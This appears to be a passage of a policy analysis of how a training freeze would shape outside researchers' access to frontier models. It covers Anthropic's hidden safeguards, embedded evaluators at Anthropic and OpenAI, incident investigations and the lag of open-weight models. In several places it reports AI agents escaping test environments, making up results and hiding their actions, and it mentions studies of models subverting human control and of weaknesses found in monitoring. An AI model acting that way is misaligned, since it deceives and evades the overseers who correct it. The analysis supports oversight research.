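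These errors mainly affect people whose subject resembles something dangerous. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at a nonprofit, criticized Anthropic's handling of the launch in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. One reader who studies genomic language models commented that they wouldn't even try Fable. Another said a classifier had flagged a question about why so few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. These anecdotes can't show how common the problem was.

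Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the behavior that worried the government. The company said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. That could inconvenience researchers in almost any field, since so many write code.

Fable 5 also came with a new rule under which Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Some researchers work with medical records or interviews under agreements that may forbid this, and they might have to use another model.

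### Hidden limits on AI research

At first, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic's launch announcement said Opus 4.8 would visibly take over in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The system card, a document about testing and safeguards, added a fourth area, frontier language model development. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with this, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version.

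The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's reasons for the restrictions. Recent models had become able to speed up their own development, and the company feared helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but those terms would not stop the developers most willing to break them. The restricted work included building pretraining software and designing AI chips.

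Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That could still be a large share of an affected group's work. If those organizations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests, or a smaller share if they were unusually heavy users.

Safety researchers feared that the limits might affect them. They often change how a model is trained or study its internals to make it safer, and such work can look like ordinary model development when judged only from the request. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations with many friends in safety research in the day after the limits came to light. Almost none could tell whether their own work would trigger the limits, which made them very reluctant to use Fable.

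Hiding the limits made errors harder to correct. Complaints from users whose harmless work was blocked by a classifier had previously helped Anthropic improve it. With hidden limits, users couldn't report a mistake because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from a limit or from the difficulty of the task. The limits could also have distorted research on the model itself, since an evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could develop AI might have recorded the performance of a deliberately weakened version.

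One argument for hiding the safeguards was security, since some attacks work by trial and error and a visible refusal shows the attacker which attempts failed. Anthropic's own explanation was more about speed. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. Hidden ones could be narrower and produce very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

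Anthropic changed course within two days of the launch and apologized, telling *WIRED*, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, users would be told when Opus 4.8 answered a flagged request, as they were in the other restricted areas. The company's explanation implies that the visible version would flag more harmless work. One commenter on the forum post described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The commenter said that the quality of the work was high and that only the notice revealed the switch.

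The limits themselves remained, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop them entirely. Lambert was sad to see them but had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually. He lost more trust over the secrecy than over the restriction.

### Would a freeze tighten the limits?

A freeze would probably give companies and governments a stronger reason to restrict help with AI development. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. During a training stop, such help could let someone secretly train a better model, or find ways to get more out of the training runs that were still legal. Under a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, governments might require companies to refuse to give this help. A leading company would also have a commercial motive, since it could no longer extend its lead and would want to slow down anyone catching up.

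Limits in other areas might loosen as the classifiers improved. Anthropic says it will keep refining them to reduce false positives, and in a freeze it could spend months or years correcting their errors on the same model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and without new launches they could concentrate on models already in use. However, attackers would also have longer to study those models for weaknesses, and Anthropic's response to the weakness reported in June made false positives more common.

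I expect limits on security and biology to relax more than limits on AI research. A better classifier can recognize most debugging as harmless. Separating safety research from capability research would be harder, because the same experiment may serve both.

Companies could instead decide partly by who is asking. Lambert wanted Anthropic to set up a program that gave academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards, and saw any remaining concern as a problem of checking customers' identities. This would spare approved researchers many of the false positives, but Anthropic would have to decide who counted as a researcher.

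## Would companies still open their strongest models to outside safety researchers without new releases?

Companies would probably keep admitting a few chosen evaluators, on terms the companies could change, and keep most academics out. Only some of their reasons for giving special access depend on having a new model to launch. People who test a model before its release can find dangers that staff missed, and companies can use the results in the system card and for good publicity. A freeze would end this testing once companies had released the models they had already finished. Companies also let outsiders in to investigate accidents, attract staff, get useful research, comply with the law and prove that they are keeping a promise.

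| Why a company gives access | Does it need a launch? | Likely effect of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, system cards, launch publicity | Yes | Ends when the last finished model goes on sale |
| Recruiting people who care about safety | No | Weakens if companies hire fewer researchers |
| Useful research, such as finding flaws in monitoring | No | Continues while staff run powerful models |
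| Investigating incidents | No | Continues, perhaps with fewer incidents |
| Legal duties | Depends on the law | Continues for models still on sale |
| Proof that the company is keeping a pause | No | Grows, but may not include use of the model |

The right-hand column is inference. The events of 2026 offer a partial test, because companies slowed some of their training and widened outside access in the same few months.

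### Access that depends on a launch

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, announced in December 2024, let safety researchers apply to use the company's "next frontier models" before release. OpenAI invited them to build either new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of harms that widely used models couldn't yet cause. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. In a freeze, a program like this would have no purpose once OpenAI had released its last finished model.

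Anthropic shares its nonpublic models only with a few partners, who test them before deployment. If Anthropic had nothing left to deploy, those partnerships would lose their stated purpose.

Government testing is also tied to releases. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a US order under which developers can choose to give the federal government access to certain models 30 days before a planned release. The Commerce Department has also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials want to understand the security implications of powerful models before they go on sale. Government testers aren't outside researchers in the sense used here, but a freeze would affect them in much the same way, because the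 30-day period would never start without a planned release.

METR's record suggests that an established evaluator would keep much of its work. Its *Updates* page lists eight assessments of companies' models, risk reports or monitoring systems between March and early November 2026. Only two were pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In the other six, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models or tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents working internally. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before deployment is not enough, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it.

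Some of that work still depends indirectly on new models. Anthropic's risk reports keep changing partly because its models do. If the models stayed the same for two years, a third or fourth review might find little new, and Anthropic might see less reason to prepare one.

An assessment on a fixed schedule would be easier to continue without new releases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans for regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. The first pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and resulted in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review nonpublic evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private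 report for each company. The companies decided which nonpublic evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control.

That pilot is the closest precedent for special access during a freeze. Four competitors opened their internal models for a month METR chose in advance, with no shared launch to prepare for. But they were all still developing stronger models, so the pilot can't show whether they would do the same every year with nothing new to assess.

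### What companies gain between launches

Accidents give companies a reason to admit outsiders at short notice. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its models were responsible. It then announced that METR would assess the models' behavior. METR published an investigation on August 26, about seven weeks after the incident began, and Amodei cited it in September when explaining why AI companies should slow down.

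METR had meanwhile proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks investigators need. They should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behavior in similar situations. They also need permission to interview staff, and either complete transcripts or the environments where the incident happened. They should be able to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar behavior occurred in training. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

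Incidents would continue during a freeze as long as companies kept running AI agents. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, making up results or hiding what they had done. If its models stayed the same, a company could fix many of these problems over time, so incidents might become rarer and demand for investigators might fall.

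A freeze would also prevent ablation tests on frontier models, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behavior changes. METR suggests these tests for the most thorough inquiries. Under the compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could repeat a training run at frontier scale, even to find the cause of an accident. Investigators would have to rely on smaller models or records of the original run.

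Companies also get useful work from the outside researchers they let in. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one employee to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which the companies could fix. Companies would still have this reason to give access during a freeze, because they would still need to monitor the models they use.

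However, it favors outsiders whose findings help the company. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, is placing researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A sociologist studying how a model affects its users offers OpenAI less and may produce bad publicity.

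The effect of recruitment is harder to predict. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices help a company hire, so rivals copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that admits outside evaluators can push others to admit them too. But this pressure depends on companies competing for the same people, and a training stop would probably reduce hiring, at least of those who train frontier models.

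### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which would not depend on new releases. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A freeze would strengthen that reason for access more than any other.

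By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish conclusions. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has also had early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

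Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the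 important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

An academic who reads the assessment therefore learns what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning. A freeze might make this worse by giving Anthropic and governments more reason to keep the company's methods from other developers.

METR has reached conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

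Critics doubt that this makes METR an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. METR runs on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

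METR's critical reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need an AI company to pay its salaries. Neither fact resolves Gyges's concern about revocable access. That concern would be more serious in a freeze, because a company with no upcoming launches would have fewer occasions when losing an evaluator's approval would embarrass it.

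A freeze would also change the evaluators' work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to employees. Without frontier training, they would presumably spend more time examining models already in use and checking that the company had stopped frontier training.

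Checking for a secret training run is different from studying a model. An inspector would look at what the company's chips were doing, how much power they drew and what the staff were working on, and might never prompt the model. So a company could prove that it was keeping to a pause without giving outside researchers any new access to the model.

The claim that no one was training a better model would at least be clear enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Even after evaluators had confirmed that training had stopped, they would need deep access to the existing models to study whether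 they were safe.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On November 16, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilots' terms are considerably more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested.

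*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the compute but does not pay Transluce. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

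Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training encourages a model to subvert human control and whether tests can bring out such behavior. It will also look for instances of this behavior in OpenAI's own use of its models, and examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

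Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx says employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen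 these relationships over time.

The restrictions may already be affecting the work. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to offer them and it chose credible partners, but he thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different and weaker promise, the September White House accord. It had also asked outside assessors to follow seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

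Several of the pilots examine training. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model and records of its attempts at tasks. OpenAI could keep these during a freeze, and evaluators could spend longer on one important run because no newer one would replace it. But the Transluce and Apollo pilots last only weeks or months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Evaluators who wanted access throughout a two-year freeze would have to renegotiate it, perhaps several times.

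The timing somewhat supports the prediction that a slowdown can widen access. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators less than a month after it announced its August pause, and Anthropic made its commitment in the essay that proposed slowing down. But both companies were still launching models and expected to resume training, so the year's events are little evidence of how a company would act after two years with nothing to launch.

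### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators rely on staff who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and contact with METR was part of the dispute. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages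 about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. Even if OpenAI's complaint about confidential information was valid, the dismissals could have made its remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators. That matters because an evaluator who can read documents but hears little from staff may not know which documents to ask for.

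This problem would persist under a freeze because staff would still know things that companies wanted to keep confidential, including whether anyone was working around the freeze. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement, so it would need stronger protection for employees than a company's own disclosure policy provides.

### Duties that don't depend on a launch

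The strongest existing duty to provide access comes from the European Union. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code doesn't define how deep "appropriate" access must be, but it specifies when a company should provide access and to which model versions.

A company that has signed the code should normally have independent evaluators test a model that could pose large-scale risks before releasing it. There are exceptions, for example if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators. This duty would rarely apply in a freeze, because a launch triggers it.

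A second duty covers models already on sale. As part of monitoring them, a signatory should give enough independent evaluators free access to each model's most capable marketed version, including any written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Models that are as safe as one already assessed are again exempt. Because this duty doesn't depend on a new release, it would continue through a freeze for as long as the model stayed on the EU market.

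This second duty has limits, however. The company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and applies them itself, and API access can be enough to meet the duty. The duty also doesn't cover a model that the company has never put on the market. A university group could apply, but it has no right to a place under the code.

In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for outside scrutiny but does not legally require it. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company sets up controls, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work,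 and a board committee oversees the process.

The controls apply during deployment as well as training, so a company that had stopped training but still sold its models would presumably need an outside evaluator. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting or consulting firm. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, so commercial firms may well take much of this work.

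Amodei wants Congress to go further and require embedded evaluators at frontier companies, under legislation he outlined in November. If the requirement applied to any company that has a frontier model, it would continue through a freeze, and companies could no longer withdraw evaluators' access whenever they chose. If it applied only to companies training one, it could end just when evaluators were needed to confirm that training had stopped.

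### What happens to held-back models

The effect of a stop also depends on what companies do with models they have finished but not released. If a company finishes a stronger model every three months and releases each one three months later, its staff are always one model ahead of the public.

If the company stopped training but kept releasing, it would put its last model on sale within three months. Staff and outsiders would then be using the same generation, though staff would still have deeper access to it. If the company stopped both training and releases, staff would stay one model ahead while the freeze lasted. If it stopped only releases, staff would be five models ahead after a year.

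A freeze that followed a frightening accident could easily stop companies from opening their newest models to outsiders. A company would probably consider its newest model the most dangerous one, and would have little commercial need to release it quickly if no competitor could overtake it. An unreleased research prototype took part in the Hugging Face attack along with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models that outsiders most need to study may be among the ones companies hold back.

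Special access would only partly make up for this. Transluce can test at least one internal OpenAI model, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such a restriction may normally matter for only a few months, until the model goes on sale, but during a long release stop it could keep the results secret for years. Academics would find these terms particularly hard to accept because they need to publish.

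Anthropic's Mythos releases are an example of whom a company may choose when it shares a model selectively. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix security flaws in important software. The partners it named were mostly large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, and after the suspension the US government let some American organizations regain access first.

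Both decisions had a reasonable basis. A company that maintains software used by millions of people can do more with a powerful bug-finding model than most university groups. But if companies and governments chose partners this way during a freeze, they would favor organizations that could defend important systems and that the US government trusted. Someone who wanted to study how Mythos deceives its users would have a weaker claim to access, especially if they worked outside the US.

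### Why most academics would still be outside

METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Even counting the other evaluators, probably only dozens of outsiders have deep access to a frontier company. Companies invite these organizations and negotiate terms with each of them, so a professor can't get this access by filling in an application. Transluce's staff must also pass a check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

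Security gives companies a reason to limit how many outside groups get access. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Many university departments would be easier to break into than an organization that regularly handles AI companies' secrets.

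Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site with company equipment. That is practical for a nonprofit that can send staff to San Francisco for several months, but much harder for a professor with classes to teach or a research group in another country.

A freeze could make wider access easier to arrange. Companies would have more chips to spare, and they could spend time building a secure research service instead of preparing the next launch. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access feasible through an API. But the reasons for access that would remain during a freeze mostly apply to people who find a company's faults privately or certify that it is keeping its promises. A few trusted organizations can do both, so a company would have little reason of its own to build such a service for everyone else.

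## Would open-weight models catch up with a frontier that stood still?

Outside researchers don't need a company's approval to study a model whose weights they can download. If the best of these models matched the best closed ones, academics could inspect and retrain a frontier model even if OpenAI or Anthropic would never give them access to its own. At recent rates of progress, catching up would take about a year from late 2026, though reasonable assumptions give a range of four months to more than two years. A freeze could slow that progress, because trailing developers need large training runs and partly copy the leaders.

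### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3. A closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had first passed that score on March 5, so K3's lag was a little over four months. When K3 launched, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, about five points higher.

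Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged eight points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag since January 2023 averaged three months, or about seven points.

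The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch's researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Anyone can see the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model to do well on it, or include the questions in the training data by accident. One analysis compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a score threshold to when an open-weight model did, with thresholds usually set at every 5%. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private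 ones.

The private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which sometimes slightly degrade the models' performance. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers, which could have raised those developers' scores. But the analysis suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer than on either kind of test, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers.

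Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and fell to 3.4 months by June 2026. That method scores old models on today's hard tests, where they all do poorly, so its early figures are unreliable.

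Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each "era". Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the start of the era of AI agents. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work.

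K3 may have been a smaller advance than it looked. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that it had cut the lag behthe frontier from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on trend for Chinese models, and he thinks benchmarks overstate its practical performance.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports more favorable figures from Z.ai itself, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws.

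The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag depended on the length of the task. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

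None of these estimates covers models that companies haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI launched it. They suppose that Anthropic finished training the model behind Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, which would make the delay 114 days. Open-weight models are therefore probably several months further behind the models that company staff use than behind the ones on sale.

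### How long would it take to close the gap?

A capability lag reflects how fast the frontier moved in the past. In a freeze, the time open-weight models needed to catch up would equal the gap in points divided by their rate of progress from then on.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. If open-weight models improved at that pace while the frontier stood still, they would close an eight-point gap in about seven months. At half that pace, they would take about 14 months.

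Seven months is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch measured for the same eight points. Most of the difference comes from the lenient test, since the strict version gives six months. The frontier had also been rising faster than its average. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it gained nearly nine points in about five months, a rate of 20 points a year. At that rate the leaders could build an eight-point lead in under five months, but followers gaining 14 points a year would need seven months to close it.

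Fourteen points a year may slightly overstate how fast open-weight models improve. Between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best open-weight score rose from 139.7 to 157.3, or about 12 points a year.

The eight-point gap is also out of date. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It scored 55 on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on that index. Moonshot had published the weights by November 5. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis scored at 65, and the gap grew from three points to ten.

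In April, the gap was six points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 60 that month, but the newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 53 in October, so the company seems to have rescaled its index. The six-point and ten-point gaps therefore aren't directly comparable.

Epoch AI's scale is better suited to the calculation. Epoch's November 11 newsletter put Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. If K3.1 Pro is as good as GPT-6 Astra, as its score from Artificial Analysis suggests, it trails Fable 5.2 by about 5 points. If it is no better than K3, it trails by about 17. If open-weight models instead kept gaining 12 points a year after K3, the best of them would have reached about 161 in early November, 13 points behind Fable 5.2.

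| Assumption about the gap | Gap in points | Catch-up at 14 points a year | Catch-up at 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 months | 14 months |
| K3.1 Pro equals GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Open-weight models stayed on trend after K3 | 13 | 11 months | 22 months |
| K3.1 Pro is no better than K3 | 17 | 15 months | 29 months |

The 13-point estimate seems the most plausible. K3.1 Pro is presumably better than K3, but the results on private tests are a reason to doubt that it has caught up with GPT-6 Astra. The scores can also move by a couple of points. GPT-5.5 Pro's rose from 159.4 in Epoch's May data to 161.7 in September.

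If companies' best unreleased models are 114 days ahead of their public ones, counting them would widen the gap by about four points at the frontier's average pace. Open-weight developers would then need roughly four more months to match the models company staff had when the freeze began.

The nearest precedent for a frontier standing still is the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. At launch, GPT-4 was about 16 points ahead of LLaMA-65B, a Meta model whose weights researchers could get. The first open-weight model in Epoch's data to pass GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

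That is about 12 points a year, the same pace as from R1 to K3. But no one had stopped frontier training in 2023. Meta could use as much compute as it could afford and draw on whatever other companies published. In a freeze, open-weight developers might not be able to do either.

### What trailing developers depend on

Trailing developers have sometimes needed more compute than the company they were trying to match. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as GPT-4.

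More recently, open-weight models have come close to the frontier with far less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's launch. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Better training methods could account for some of that reduction, as could copying GPT-5 or its rivals. The true reduction may also be smaller, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative and K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

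Trailing developers also rely on the leaders to show them what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a promising new method and pulls ahead, then others work out the method and close the gap until the next one reopens it. If frontier training stopped, the followers could finish copying existing methods while no one opened a new gap.

A research ban could stop open-weight developers from copying the leading companies' methods too. They would have less published work to learn from, and might not be allowed to rediscover what those companies had kept secret. They need this research even if they invent nothing themselves. Interconnects credits K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and model design.

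Developers can also copy from a stronger model through distillation, which means training on its answers. This is easier than writing good training examples from scratch, and it can transfer skills that the stronger model's developer never explained publicly.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much distillation contributes. Cloutier and colleagues mention it as one reason methods don't stay secret, but don't estimate its effect. Mowshowitz suspects that K3's practical performance may be roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of its size, 2.8 trillion weights. If so, distillation from the newest closed models may have added little, although it could still have helped earlier Kimi models.

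If distillation supplied a third of open-weight progress (an invented figure) and companies managed to block it, the pace would fall from 14 points a year to about 9. Closing a 13-point gap would take about 17 months instead of 11.

A freeze wouldn't by itself prevent distillation. Trailing developers could keep training on the best closed models' answers as long as those models stayed on sale, and no newer model would make the answers obsolete. But the models' owners would have the same commercial reason to block distillation as to limit other help with AI development, and Anthropic already screens for distillation on Fable 5. Outsiders also couldn't distill a model that its developer had never offered them.

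### If only American companies stopped

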